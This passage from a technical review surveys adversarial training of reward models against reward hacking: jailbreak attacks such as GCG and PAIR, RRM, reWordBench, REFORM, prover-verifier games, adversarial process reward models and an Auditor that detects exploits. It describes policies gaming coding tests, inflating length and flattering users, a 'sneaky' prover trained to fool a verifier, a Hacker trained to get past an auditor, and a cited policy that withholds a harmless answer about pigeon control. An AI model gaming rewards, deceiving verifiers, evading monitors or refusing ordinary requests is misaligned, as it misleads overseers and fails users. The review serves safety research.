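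In chatbots, adversarial training on perturbed embeddings can protect against some text attacks. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) introduced this approach because searching through token combinations took too much compute to repeat throughout training. According to *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026), the approach considerably improved robustness to attacks on discrete text while using orders of magnitude less compute than training on such attacks.

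The protection was uneven, however. In *MixAT*'s tests on Zephyr-7B, a chatbot with 7 billion parameters, embedding training cut the success rate of GCG, the gradient-guided suffix attack, from 85% to 12.5%. But PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the harmful request, still succeeded 55% of the time, down from 97.5%. On Llama-3-8B, PAIR's success rate did not fall. Applying the embedding shifts to requests that had already been reworded worked much better. On Zephyr-7B, at least one attack in the test set succeeded for 15% of requests with this mixture, compared with 67.5% with embedding training.

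PAIR is probably closer than GCG to the threat a reward model faces, because a policy in RLHF also rewords and restructures its answers. The mixture suggests running PGD around altered responses. The Waterloo combination comes close to this, but it perturbs the original text with PGD and adds the edited copies through a separate penalty.

Another option is to search harder for text attacks. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained language models to ignore malicious instructions hidden in documents. During training, they kept the strongest of 240 attempted attacks, and they cut attack success rates by factors of 1.5 to 14.5 compared with an earlier defence trained on weak, fixed attacks. A developer could search this hard for attacks on a reward model, instead of making one edit per response, but this would take more compute.

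### Little loss of accuracy

Unlike adversarially trained image classifiers, the Waterloo reward models lost almost no accuracy on ordinary inputs. The accuracy figures in the table are averages over RewardBench 2 and a second benchmark made from human preferences.

| Reward model | Ordinary | Combined, medium | Combined, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 63.3% | 62.9% | 62.9% |
| 8 billion parameters | 66.9% | 67.8% | 67.1% |

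Differences this small could easily be noise. Tamber and colleagues also made a large drop in accuracy unlikely by looking for strengths that kept the loss on ordinary held-out pairs below that of the undefended model. Stronger training might well have lowered accuracy more. Still, strong training on gradient-guided swaps cut the success rate of string edits from 93.3% to 30.3% and lowered average accuracy by only half a point. No comparable trade-off is known for image classifiers.

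A reward model that learns not to reward typos, random token swaps or stray sentences probably loses little that it needs for judging ordinary responses, as with FAR AI's gibberish suffixes. Training it not to reward longer answers or more lists might harm its judgement more, because those changes sometimes do improve a response.

The extra training also took little compute. Combined training of a 3-billion-parameter reward model took about nine hours on four Nvidia H100 GPUs, or 36 GPU-hours. Testing the defence properly meant running the gradient-guided attack on the finished model, which took another 24 GPU-hours, two-thirds as much as the training.

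### A small gain in RLHF

Tamber and colleagues tested whether a hardened reward model produces a better chatbot, which the edit attacks can't show. They trained policies with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, each against reward models of the same size. They compared ordinary reward models with combined ones at medium and high strength, using KL penalties of 0.01 and 0.02.

Policies trained on hardened reward models drifted less from their starting point. KL per token was highest with the ordinary reward model, lower with the medium-strength one, and lowest with the high-strength one. Less drift is consistent with less reward hacking but is not direct evidence of it, since a reward model that gives the policy less to learn from could also reduce drift. The more important question is whether the responses were also better.

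Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, compared the 8-billion-parameter policies' responses to 1,774 prompts from two chatbot benchmarks. It received each pair in both orders and scored it from −2 to 2. The table shows how often the policy trained on the medium-strength reward model beat the policy trained on the ordinary one.

| KL penalty | Win | Tie | Loss | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
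| 0.01 | 46.3% | 11.1% | 42.6% | +0.07 |
| 0.02 | 46.1% | 14.0% | 39.9% | +0.10 |

The differences were statistically significant but small. Excluding ties, the policy trained on the hardened reward model won about 52% of comparisons at the lower penalty and 54% at the higher one. RLHF itself had a larger effect. At the lower penalty, the policy trained on the ordinary reward model beat the original chatbot 55.5% of the time and lost 39.2%, with an average score of +0.29. Training with the medium-strength reward model instead raised that average to +0.34.

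The high-strength reward model did about as well as the medium one, with no significant difference. Its accuracy on ordinary preferences was almost the same as the undefended model's, so better accuracy probably doesn't explain the gain. This is the best evidence in the study that robustness itself helped the policy.

A language model judged all the responses, and the Adv-RM experiments had shown how far such a judge can differ from human annotators. A preference of two to four points over an even split could partly reflect the judge's bias toward a certain length or style, and there was no gold reward model to check the result against.

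The runs may also have been too short to show a larger benefit. Each policy went through the training prompts only once, and even the policy trained on the ordinary reward model was better than the chatbot it started from. Adv-RM's benefit came mostly late in training, and the Waterloo study did not train its policies that far, so the two methods' gains are not directly comparable.

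## Training on altered responses and on failures the model finds itself

Training attackers takes up more than half of Adv-RM's compute. Cheaper methods train no attackers. They build new preference pairs by a fixed rule, or use the reward model's scores to steer a language model towards responses the reward model misjudges. The way they build a pair determines which response should win, so nobody has to grade it. This saves a lot of money but limits which failures they can train on.

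### Responses paired with the wrong prompt

Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so a reward model can often pick the winner without using the prompt. If the winning response is longer in 80% of pairs, a model that only counts tokens gets 80% of them right. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tried to remove this shortcut by training the reward model on responses paired with prompts they don't answer.

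They argue that annotators may prefer a response because it serves the prompt well or because of artifacts, which are features that don't depend on the prompt, such as length, bold type or a stock opening phrase. If the two always occur together in the training data, the data isn't enough to determine which one drove the annotators' choices. Moving a response to a different prompt separates them, because the response keeps its length and formatting but no longer answers the question.

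For each prompt, RRM borrows the response pairs of two other prompts chosen at random. That makes six responses, two on-topic and four off-topic, and 15 possible pairs, which RRM labels as follows:

- If both responses are on-topic, keep the annotators' choice (1 pair).
- If only one is on-topic, it wins (8 pairs).
- If neither is on-topic, call it a tie (6 pairs).

The method needs no new text or annotation. A model that only counts tokens gets about half of the eight mixed pairs right, so its accuracy on the nine pairs with a winner falls from 80% to about 53%.

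Liu and colleagues also offer a proof that training on the enlarged dataset removes any causal link from artifacts to preferences. This claim seems too strong, because the original pairs are still in the data and the preferred response is still longer in 80% of them. A model could learn to check relevance first and then prefer the longer response whenever both are on-topic. It would get all 14 new labels right and keep its length bias in RLHF, where nearly everything the policy writes is on-topic. Dropping the length preference altogether may be easier for a network to learn, but only experiments can show whether that happens.

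Liu and colleagues tested RRM on a reward model with 9 billion parameters that reads both responses at once, and its RewardBench accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. They then trained policies with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns directly from preference pairs, without a reward model scoring each new response during training. The policy based on RRM scored 8.31 out of ten on MT-Bench, a chatbot test, compared with 7.27 for the one based on the ordinary reward model. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 52.5%, compared with 33.5%.

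These gains are large, and longer answers are unlikely to explain the second one, because it is adjusted for length. But DPO usually works from a fixed set of pairs, so it doesn't test what happens when a policy keeps searching for new responses that the reward model overrates. In the Adv-RM experiments, which did test this, RRM performed well but was less stable than Adv-RM.

Later work has also tried to make reward models more sensitive to qualities that ought to matter, instead of less sensitive to those that ought not to. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) attributes the first approach to Crome, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), and the second to RRM. Crome generates answers that differ in one of the qualities that ought to matter, so that the reward model learns to respond to it.

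### Changes that should not affect the ranking

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, measured how much leading reward models depend on surface features. They applied 28 kinds of change to the preference pairs in RewardBench, including these:

- **Templates.** They put ten quotation marks on each side of the text, added spaces around punctuation, or placed the chosen response before the prompt with an instruction to ignore it.
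- **Everyday noise.** They added typos, paraphrased the text with a language model, or translated it into Spanish and back five times.
- **Changes for one subject.** They renamed the variables in computer programs, or added the comment "# bad" to every line of the correct program and "# good" to every line of the wrong one.

Some of these changes make a response slightly worse. For example, a reader might reasonably mark down an answer wrapped in twenty quotation marks. Wu and colleagues therefore required only the ranking to stay the same, not the scores. If both responses get the same quotation marks, the better one should still score higher.

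They tested ten of RewardBench's top models, ranging from 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. Seven gave scores, and three were language models that named the better response. Accuracy dropped sharply for all ten, and under some changes they did worse than guessing. The drops were similar for small and large models and for both designs. The scoring model with the highest original accuracy lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes.

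A benchmark can hide this weakness. In RewardBench's mathematics questions, every correct solution puts its final answer in a box, while every wrong one puts it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one model's accuracy fell from above 95% to 73%, apparently because it had been relying partly on the box to identify correct solutions.

Nobody searched for the changes that would hurt a particular model most, so a real attacker should do more damage. Accuracy also misses some of the instability, because certain changes moved the scores a long way but left the rankings mostly intact, and RLHF trains on the scores. *Reward Auditor* (2025) later proposed statistical tests that compare a reward model's behaviour on the same examples before and after a change, to establish whether the model is reliable under that change.

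### Pulling paraphrases to the same score

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. Their training data had human ratings instead of pairwise choices, so the loss was

(r(y) − s)² + α · (r(y) − r(y′))²

where s is the human rating, y the response, y′ its paraphrase and α the weight of the penalty, normally 10. For comparison, they trained another model that treated each paraphrase as an ordinary example with the same rating. Suppose the rating is 3.0 and the model gives the original 2.5 and the paraphrase 3.5. Both are off by 0.5, so the comparison method's loss is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The penalty method's loss is 0.25 + 10 × 1.0² = 10.25, because it punishes the disagreement much more than the errors.

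The table shows accuracy before and after the 28 changes, averaged over the examples each change applies to. "Chat Hard" contains conversations with subtle differences, "Safety" tests refusals, and "Reasoning" covers code and mathematics.

| Category | Ordinary training | Paraphrases as extra examples | Paraphrase penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 93.0% → 80.8% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
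| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 54.1% | 67.5% → 54.6% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 79.8% → 72.6% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 85.2% → 67.0% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

Wu and colleagues emphasise that the penalty roughly halved the drop in accuracy on Chat and Chat Hard. On Chat Hard, however, more than half of that improvement came from the penalised model starting with lower accuracy on the original pairs. On Safety, the penalised model's drop was also smaller, but it was less accurate both before and after the changes.

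Wu and colleagues reply that quirks like the boxed answers inflate accuracy on the original benchmark, so accuracy after the changes is the better guide to quality. That is reasonable, and by that measure the penalty raised scores by three to four points in three categories and lowered them by two in Safety. They suggest that Safety did worse because the training data had no safety examples, but the data had no code or mathematics either, and Reasoning still improved.

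The training also helped against types of change it had never included, and in two categories it helped more with these than with paraphrases. On Chat Hard, the drop under paraphrasing barely moved (6.6 to 6.4 points), while the drop under other changes fell from 17.1 to 8.9. On Reasoning, the drop under paraphrasing rose slightly, while the drop under other changes fell from 21.9 to 16.6. The penalty may work more by making scores less sensitive to surface features in general than by teaching the model to recognise paraphrases. This reduced sensitivity probably gives only limited protection, since Tamber and colleagues found that their own version of paraphrase training hardly helped against attacks that search for the most damaging edit.

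The penalised reward model also led to better responses. Wu and colleagues used it to pick the best of 64 responses, and separately fine-tuned a policy on responses picked this way. Llama-3-70B-Instruct judged the results better than those from the ordinary reward model in up to 59% of comparisons, and the results were similar under stricter control for length. That model also wrote the training paraphrases, so an independent judge would be more convincing. Best-of-64 selection also applies only mild optimisation pressure, about 3.2 nats of KL, so it's unclear how the reward model would perform in a long training run.

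### Letting the reward model find its own mistakes

Rules like these don't depend on what a particular reward model gets wrong. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) describe REFORM, a method that uses the reward model's own scores to find good responses that it scores too low and bad responses that it scores too high.

To find underrated good responses, they start with a language model already trained to follow the preferences in the dataset. At each step it proposes its five likeliest next tokens, and REFORM picks the one with the lowest value of

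r(text so far + token) − α · log π(token)

Here r is the reward model's score for the unfinished response, π(token) is the probability the language model gives the token, and α sets how much fluency matters. Suppose "dangerous" has a probability of 0.6 and would bring the score to 1.0, while "DANGEROUS" has a probability of 0.1 and would bring it to −0.5. With α = 0.5, the values are 1.26 and 0.65. REFORM picks the token with the lower value, so it writes the word in capitals. With α = 2, the values are 2.02 and 4.11, so it writes the word in lower case.

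The search for bad responses that the reward model overrates uses a second language model, trained on the same data with the labels flipped so that it tends to write bad responses, and picks tokens that raise the reward model's score. Each response is therefore labelled good or bad according to which language model wrote it. For example, a model that has learned to refuse harmful requests should still refuse when it is limited to its five most likely tokens at each step.

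The full procedure has five steps:

1. Train a reward model on the preference data in the usual way.
2. Select the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which are the ones it ranks most confidently. Earlier work by Pathmanathan and others had found that such pairs have a strong influence on training.
3. Generate an underrated good response and an overrated bad one for each selected pair.
4. Keep those that reverse the ranking. A good one must score below the original rejected response, and a bad one above the original chosen response.
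5. Add the corrected pairs to the data and train a new reward model from scratch.

For the Anthropic Helpful–Harmless dataset (HH), this increased the training data from 42,537 pairs to 46,790, while their version of RRM used 340,296. The increase is almost exactly two new pairs for each selected one, which suggests that step 4 removed almost nothing. But Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that the search did not cover all overrated bad responses, so 46,790 may be the count before filtering.

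Step 5 was necessary. On PKU BeaverTails, a second safety dataset, the original reward model ranked 68.75% of test pairs correctly and the retrained one 67.01%. When Pathmanathan and Huang instead fine-tuned the existing reward model on the new pairs alone, accuracy fell to 51.5%, barely better than guessing. Adding a penalty for changing the model's internal representations raised accuracy only to 52.3%.

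### What the 35–45% improvement measures

Pathmanathan and Huang published REFORM at ACL, a leading language-processing conference, in July 2026. The abstract claims an average robustness improvement of 35–45% but doesn't say what improved by that much. A workshop version, in which Pathmanathan and Huang make the same claim, measures robustness only by the drop in win rate. The win rate is the share of test pairs in which the preferred response outscores the rejected one, and the drop is

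100 × (win rate before − win rate after) / win rate before

The "after" figure is the win rate after one of four changes to the preferred response: padding it with words, or capitalising, repeating or misspelling its harmful words. Drops are relative, so a fall from 64% to 32% is a drop of 50%.

The 35–45% is therefore probably the average reduction in this drop. A 40% improvement would turn a drop of 50% into one of 30%, for a final win rate of about 45%. The figure could in principle mean 40 percentage points, but a cut that large would have removed nearly the whole effect, since the charts for the larger reward model, Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters, only go up to 50%. On average, REFORM was more robust than both the ordinary reward model and RRM, but the improvement was uneven, and REFORM did slightly worse than the ordinary model when the harmful words were in capitals.

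This measure is weak evidence about reward hacking because it alters only the preferred response. It tests whether the reward model underrates good text, while a policy benefits from bad text that the model overrates. The test also resembles the training, since three of its four changes (capitalised harmful words, rambling refusals and misspellings) appear among Pathmanathan and Huang's examples of the failures that REFORM found.

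An altered response passes the test if it still scores above the rejected response, even if its score is much too high. In one published example, the original chosen response explains how to attack a bank's computers, and the altered version repeats phrases such as "malware, more malware, and even advanced malware". The ordinary reward model gave the original 3.3 and the altered version −8.4, which counts as a failure. The retrained model appears to have given them 3.4 and 8.75, which counts as a success but would reward a policy trained on that score for repeating itself.

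Pathmanathan and Huang considered this risk and argue that the KL penalty, or the starting policy in best-of-n, keeps the policy from writing such text, so the reward model only has to recognise quality underneath the noise. That may hold for short runs, but the argument relies on the KL penalty to prevent reward hacking, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments the penalty worked much like early stopping.

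Other examples show a real improvement. The ordinary reward model scored a factual answer to "What is crack cocaine?" at −19.6, presumably because of the subject, and the retrained one scored it at 6.1. Tips for robbing a gas station still scored negative, though their score rose from −13.4 to −4.75.

### Policies trained with REFORM

Pathmanathan and Huang used the 7-billion-parameter reward models in three ways on BeaverTails. Gemini rated the harmfulness of the responses from 1 (complete refusal) to 5 (full compliance with a harmful request).

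- **Best-of-16:** Responses were slightly less harmful and about as readable.
- **PPO**, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF: Responses were less harmful and as readable. They used a slightly wider range of phrases but differed slightly less in meaning.
- **DPO:** Responses were less harmful and as readable, but slightly less varied by both measures.

With the 14-billion-parameter reward model, best-of-16 and DPO also produced less harmful responses, and DPO cost no variety.

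Pathmanathan and Huang call the harmfulness rating "utility", but a language model that refused every request would get a perfect score. One of their PPO examples is a response to a question about how to draft a policy for reducing the pigeon population. It begins with a warning that the model may not be allowed to answer directly, then mentions that there are several ways to try but gives none of them, an omission that a helpfulness rating would have penalised.

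None of the three tests applied much optimisation pressure. Best-of-16 amounts to about 1.8 nats of KL, and the PPO run used early stopping, so reward hacking had little time to develop. The results show that REFORM doesn't damage a policy in ordinary use, but not that it lets training continue for longer, which was Adv-RM's main benefit.

### What a known label leaves out

Each method gets free labels by restricting the responses it trains on.

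| Method | Why the label is known | What it can't train on |
|---|---|---|
| RRM | Only one response answers the prompt | Bad responses that stay on-topic, beyond those already in the data |
| Paraphrase penalty | The content hasn't changed | Any change of content |
| REFORM | The language model writes only good or only bad responses | Failures outside that model's likeliest tokens, and differences of degree |

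These labels can still be wrong. RRM assumes that a rejected response is still acceptable, which is false if the response gives instructions for a crime. An off-topic response, such as a soup recipe, would then be better, but RRM labels it as worse. Wu and colleagues checked their paraphrases only on a small scale, and a paraphrase that drops the word "not" would train the model to give similar scores to responses with opposite meanings.

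REFORM explores the most because it writes whole new responses aimed at one reward model's errors. In the Qwen model, for example, it exploited a weakness involving several languages that no fixed list of edits would have included. But its labels only separate safe responses from harmful ones. One prompt asks what to put in someone's shampoo bottle as a prank. The chosen response suggests glitter and confetti, and the rejected one suggests cat litter and crushed vitamin capsules that might cause an allergic reaction. REFORM generated a garbled refusal and defensibly ranked it above the rejected response, but its labels could not determine whether the refusal should rank above or below the chosen one.

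When Pathmanathan and Huang let the search choose from ten or more tokens instead of five, it found more overrated bad responses, but the text became less readable. They kept the limit at five to avoid training on meaningless text.

All three methods miss many of the habits that policies pick up in RLHF. When a summary doubles in length, it has new content, so it isn't a paraphrase. It is on-topic, so RRM has no rule for it, and it is harmless, so REFORM's labels don't apply. The extra length sometimes makes the summary better, but someone has to read it to find out.

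## Attackers and reward models that learn together

Adv-RM finishes hardening the reward model before policy training begins, and the rule-based methods build their extra pairs only once, so in both cases the policy trains against a fixed reward model. The alternative is to keep training both the reward model and the policy, much as adversarial training of image classifiers attacks the current weights at every step. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls this evaluator–policy co-evolution.

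*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) describes the simplest version, in which the developer alternates between fitting the reward model to all the human data collected so far and training a policy to maximise the reward model's score, in order to expose the reward model's worst errors. NVIDIA's repeated RLHF runs for Nemotron 3 Ultra followed a similar pattern. This version needs new human judgements in every cycle, so researchers have looked for other ways to tell which responses are bad.

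### Solvers told to be honest or deceptive

Labels are easiest to get in mathematics, because a program can compare a final answer with the known one. At OpenAI, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) labelled solutions to grade-school word problems this way in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. A large language model, the prover, writes solutions, and a smaller one, the verifier, scores how convincing they are. The main aim was solutions that people could check easily, but the verifier is in effect a reward model, since it learns from pairs of correct and incorrect solutions with the Bradley–Terry loss.

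The prover has two roles, set by its instructions. In the "helpful" role it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role it should write wrong ones that do. For each problem, the algorithm subtracts the average verifier score of a batch of solutions from each one's score, then sets the reward:

- If the relative score is above zero and the answer fits the role, the reward is that score.
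- If the relative score is above zero but the answer doesn't fit the role, the reward is minus that score.
- Otherwise the reward is −1.

Suppose a sneaky prover writes a wrong solution with a relative score of +0.8, a correct one with +0.3 and another wrong one with −1.1. Their rewards are 0.8, −0.3 and −1, so the prover learns to write more solutions like the first.

Training runs in rounds:

1. Reset both models to their starting weights.
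2. Train the verifier on solutions from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds, half of them correct.
3. Train the prover against this verifier with PPO.
4. Put some of the new prover's solutions into the verifier's data and start again.

Only the data changes from round to round, so this is closer to Adv-RM's separate rounds than to continuous training. All the models came from the GPT-4 family, and Kirchner and colleagues report only their relative sizes. Their main verifier had a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute.

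### A verifier that became harder to fool

With each round, the sneaky prover needed more training steps to write wrong solutions that scored as well as the helpful prover's correct ones. This could have been a side effect of the two roles sharing one set of weights, so Kirchner and colleagues also trained separate attackers with three rewards. The first was the reward above. The second gave the verifier's score for wrong answers and a fixed penalty for correct ones. The third was the verifier's score alone, as in RLHF.

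After the first round (round 0), none of the three attackers fooled a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute within 8,000 training steps. Two of them could still exploit the verifier with a thousandth of the compute until round 4. The helpful prover also became more accurate, though it improved less than a prover trained only to get the right answer. People given 45 seconds per solution could judge the helpful prover's work about as well as the original model's, but the other prover's solutions had become hard to follow.

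Stability depended on the verifier's size. Training behaved similarly for verifiers with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the prover wrote repetitive nonsense. At equal size, the verifier did not become more robust in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier like itself, but they can't rule out badly chosen settings as the cause. Adv-RM's attacker and hardened reward model were also the same size, so equal size is not always a problem.

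The results also depended on the attacker's reward. When Kirchner and colleagues used the fixed-penalty reward throughout the game, the number of steps needed to fool the verifier did not rise steadily. The two roles had developed different styles, which a very small classifier could tell apart throughout training. With the main reward, the styles also separated in the first round but became nearly indistinguishable by the last. A verifier trained on data with distinct styles can learn to recognise the sneaky style without learning to find mistakes, a problem dmz had suspected in Redwood's injury filter.

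In the experiment closest to RLHF, Kirchner and colleagues gave the prover no role and trained it on the verifier's score alone until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct. They then added correct and incorrect solutions sampled from the whole run to the next verifier's training data. Later verifiers generally withstood more training before the prover's accuracy collapsed, but they only sometimes became more robust to attackers trained on the other two rewards. Retraining on a policy's exploits therefore protected more reliably against the same kind of optimisation than against a different attacker.

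All these results depend on known answers. Kirchner and colleagues expect the method to be less useful where such answers are hard to collect, and leave human preference data to future work.

### An attacker that corrupts single steps

A process reward model scores each step of a chain of reasoning, so it should find a bad step even if a solution contains only one. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train such a model against a generator that rewrites a correct step from a reference solution to introduce an error. Both models start from Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the rewards for each outcome.

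| Generator's step | Process reward model's verdict | Generator's reward | Process reward model's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | +1 |
| Correct | Correct | −1 | +1 |
| Correct | Wrong | −1 | −1 |

The generator is rewarded only for a wrong step that the process reward model accepts. It loses a point for any correct step, so it cannot earn rewards by leaving the original unchanged.

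A rule-based program decides whether the rewritten step is wrong. It first checks that the step is close enough to the original, for example that it is between half and twice as long. It then compares the two steps' algebra and numerical values, and looks for problems such as division by zero or inconsistent units. The program needs no human labels, but it needs a full worked solution, whereas Kirchner and colleagues needed only a final answer. It may also mislabel a valid step that uses a different method from the worked solution.

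The generator's errors became subtler during training. In one problem, a die has the faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8, and its numbers change after the first roll depending on whether that roll was odd or even. After 500 training steps, the generator miscounted the odd faces. After 3,000 steps, it correctly calculated the chance of a 2 on the second roll in each case (1/3 and 1/6) but took their plain average, 1/4. An even first roll is twice as likely as an odd one, so the correct answer is the weighted average, 2/9.

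The two models take turns training, and each gets five gradient updates while the other stays fixed. Half of the process reward model's training data consists of correct reference steps. The other half comes from current and past versions of the generator, so that the process reward model keeps detecting old errors. Training took 72 GPU-hours, compared with 60 for ReST-MCTS, the strongest earlier method tested, which trains a process reward model on data from a tree search.

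### What the equilibrium theorems cover

Juneja and colleagues prove that their game has at least one Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The proof relies on the number of possible steps and verdicts being finite, and on expected rewards varying continuously with each player's probabilities. It doesn't establish how good the process reward model is at an equilibrium, where it could still misjudge many steps.

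Their second theorem gives conditions under which training converges to a unique equilibrium at a linear rate, meaning that the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. The update rule is optimistic gradient descent–ascent (OGDA):

z_next = z − η · (2F(z) − F(z_previous))

Here z contains both players' parameters, η is the learning rate, and F consists of the gradients of their losses. Using the previous gradient as well as the current one reduces the cycling that can occur when each player's update responds to the other's last update.

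The theorem requires the game to be strongly monotone, which roughly means that the two players' combined updates always pull toward the equilibrium. Juneja and colleagues add a KL penalty and an entropy bonus (a reward for keeping choices varied) to each player's objective, which makes each player's payoff strongly concave in its own strategy. They infer that the whole game is strongly monotone, but this doesn't follow in general. Suppose one player chooses x to maximise 3xy − x²/2 and the other chooses y to maximise 3xy − y²/2. Both payoffs are strongly concave in the player's own choice, and the only equilibrium is x = y = 0. But the best reply to y = 1 is x = 3, and the best reply to that is y = 9, so the players move further from the equilibrium with each reply.

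Such interaction terms cancel in a zero-sum game. Juneja and colleagues' game isn't zero-sum, so their penalties would have to outweigh the interaction. Neural networks make this harder, because a game that is well-behaved over probabilities can be badly behaved over weights. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and say they don't claim to find the equilibrium.

The experiments are better evidence on stability. With a 20-billion-parameter solver, the full method averaged 84.7% accuracy over three benchmarks. The average fell to 80.4% without the entropy bonus, 78.7% without OGDA and 77.9% without either. ReST-MCTS, which is not adversarial, averaged 81.3% on the same benchmarks, so adversarial training did better only with both the entropy bonus and OGDA.

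### Gains on harder mathematics

Juneja and colleagues mainly used the process reward model to guide four solvers with 12 to 120 billion parameters, which could try up to five versions of each step. They report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over ReST-MCTS, but the simple average of the gains in their published benchmark scores is about 2.3 points. The gain was largest on OlympiadBench (5.2 points) and JEEBench (3.1), which contain harder problems than the training data. On MATH500, which comes from the same source as the training data, accuracy fell by nearly one point.

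This pattern suggests that the attacker helped the process reward model recognise unfamiliar errors. The improvement also transferred to SciBench, a set of university science problems, with gains of 1.2 to 1.7 points over ReST-MCTS. The process reward model still missed some errors, especially when a solver used a theorem without checking that its conditions held. Juneja and colleagues think the generator rarely produced such errors, perhaps because it was too small. In a separate test, enlarging the generator from 8 to 13 billion parameters helped more than enlarging the process reward model. But the larger generator came from the older Llama 2 family, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of size.

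The result most relevant to RLHF comes from training a 12-billion-parameter policy, Gemma 3, with different rewards.

| Reward used in training | MATH500 | JEEBench | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 76.8% | 43.2% | 35.6% |
| Correct final answer | 80.0% | 48.2% | 40.0% |
| ReST-MCTS process reward model | 83.0% | 51.6% | 43.2% |
| Adversarially trained process reward model | 86.8% | 58.6% | 48.0% |

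The policy therefore improved more when trained against the hardened model than with either alternative. The final accuracies don't show whether the reward kept rising after accuracy stopped improving. That matters because Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained policies that scored above 0.9 on existing process reward models but had accuracy below 4%, though they did not test the hardened model.

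### Reading the reward model's internal representation

Outside mathematics, no program can check most answers. Beigi and colleagues, whose comparison exposed the limits of Adv-RM, keep the reward model fixed and train a separate detector called the Auditor. It is a small network of 25 to 50 million parameters. It reads the 4,096 numbers in the reward model's last layer before the score and estimates the probability A that a high-scoring response is genuinely good. A policy called the Hacker, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, learns from

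r + 0.5 · log A − KL penalty

where r is the reward model's score. If the Auditor gives a response a probability of 0.89, the middle term costs the Hacker 0.06, and at 0.21 it costs 0.78. The Hacker therefore looks for responses that score highly and also get past the Auditor.

The Auditor's good examples are preferred responses from the original preference data, which Beigi and colleagues also check against a measure of true performance on each task. Its bad examples are Hacker responses with a high value of

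S = (1 − C) · G

G is the amount by which the Hacker's response outscores the preferred one, divided by the score gap between the preferred and rejected responses. C compares the direction from the rejected response to the preferred one with the direction from the rejected response to the Hacker's, both in the reward model's internal representation. C is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.

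Suppose the rejected response scores 1.0, the preferred one 2.0 and the Hacker's 3.5, so G is 1.5. If C is 0.2, S is 1.2, and the Hacker's response looks like an exploit. If C is 0.9, S is only 0.15. The method assumes that a real improvement changes the representation in roughly the same way as going from the rejected response to the preferred one. A response that is better for a different reason could therefore be mislabelled as an exploit.

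The filter worked about as well as true labels. When trained on the filter's labels, the Auditor ranked a random genuine response above a random exploit 82% of the time, compared with 80% when trained on exploits confirmed by a true performance measure and 58% when trained on randomly chosen negatives. Beigi and colleagues also tested it on a set in which the exploits pointed in the preferred direction and the genuine responses didn't. It still reached 79%, so it had learned more than the rule used to label its training data.

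### How the Auditor changes the reward

After the game, Beigi and colleagues train a new policy on the score multiplied by a power of the Auditor's estimate:

gated reward = r · A^γ

They set γ to 2 for sycophancy and length, and to 3 for coding. With γ = 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.71 if A is 0.89 and 0.04 if A is 0.21. The gate makes sense only if scores are positive, since it would raise a suspicious response's score from −2 to nearly zero. Ordinary Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero, so a developer would have to rescale them first.

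The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The middle column gives the results when Beigi and colleagues retrained the reward model with the Hacker's responses instead of using the gate.

| Measure | Ordinary reward model | Reward model retrained on Hacker responses | Auditor's gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness score | 79.2 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Summary length in tokens | 341 | 184 | 157 |
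| Coding tasks gamed | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Coding tasks solved | 37.1% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

The gate removed most of the bad behaviour with almost no loss of helpfulness, and results were similar with the other two policy models. One likely reason is that the reward model's score discards information that its last layer still contains. Among high-scoring responses, the average score was 0.91 for genuine responses and 0.89 for exploits, while the Auditor's average estimate was 0.89 for genuine responses and 0.21 for exploits.

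Like a retrained reward model, the Auditor stops learning before the final policy starts training. It still checks every response, but it can't learn to detect exploits that the Hacker never found. Beigi and colleagues expect it to remain effective because evading it was the Hacker's training objective but isn't an ordinary policy's. However, an ordinary policy comes under similar pressure, because the gated reward also rises when a response gets past the Auditor.

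The method uses several techniques to keep the game stable. For the first 200 steps, the Auditor updates once for every five Hacker updates. After that, it updates only when the Hacker is fooling it. A store of 1,000 old responses that still fool the Auditor keeps earlier exploits in its training data, and the Hacker trains against a slowly moving average of the Auditor's weights. Training never collapsed when one setting was changed at a time, but sycophancy rose from 36.4% to 40.5% without the 200-step warm-up, and to 40.7% when the store was cut to 250 responses. The whole procedure took about 72 hours on eight Nvidia A40 GPUs.

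### Continuous training or a few rounds

None of these studies compared continuous training with a few separate rounds using the same attacker and compute, so nobody has directly measured what continuous training adds. It should keep the attacks relevant to the reward model's current weaknesses and, unlike Adv-RM, it doesn't require training a new attacker from scratch in every round. But the attacker and the reward model must each learn while the other is changing, and Juneja and colleagues' method did badly without the techniques it uses to stabilise training.

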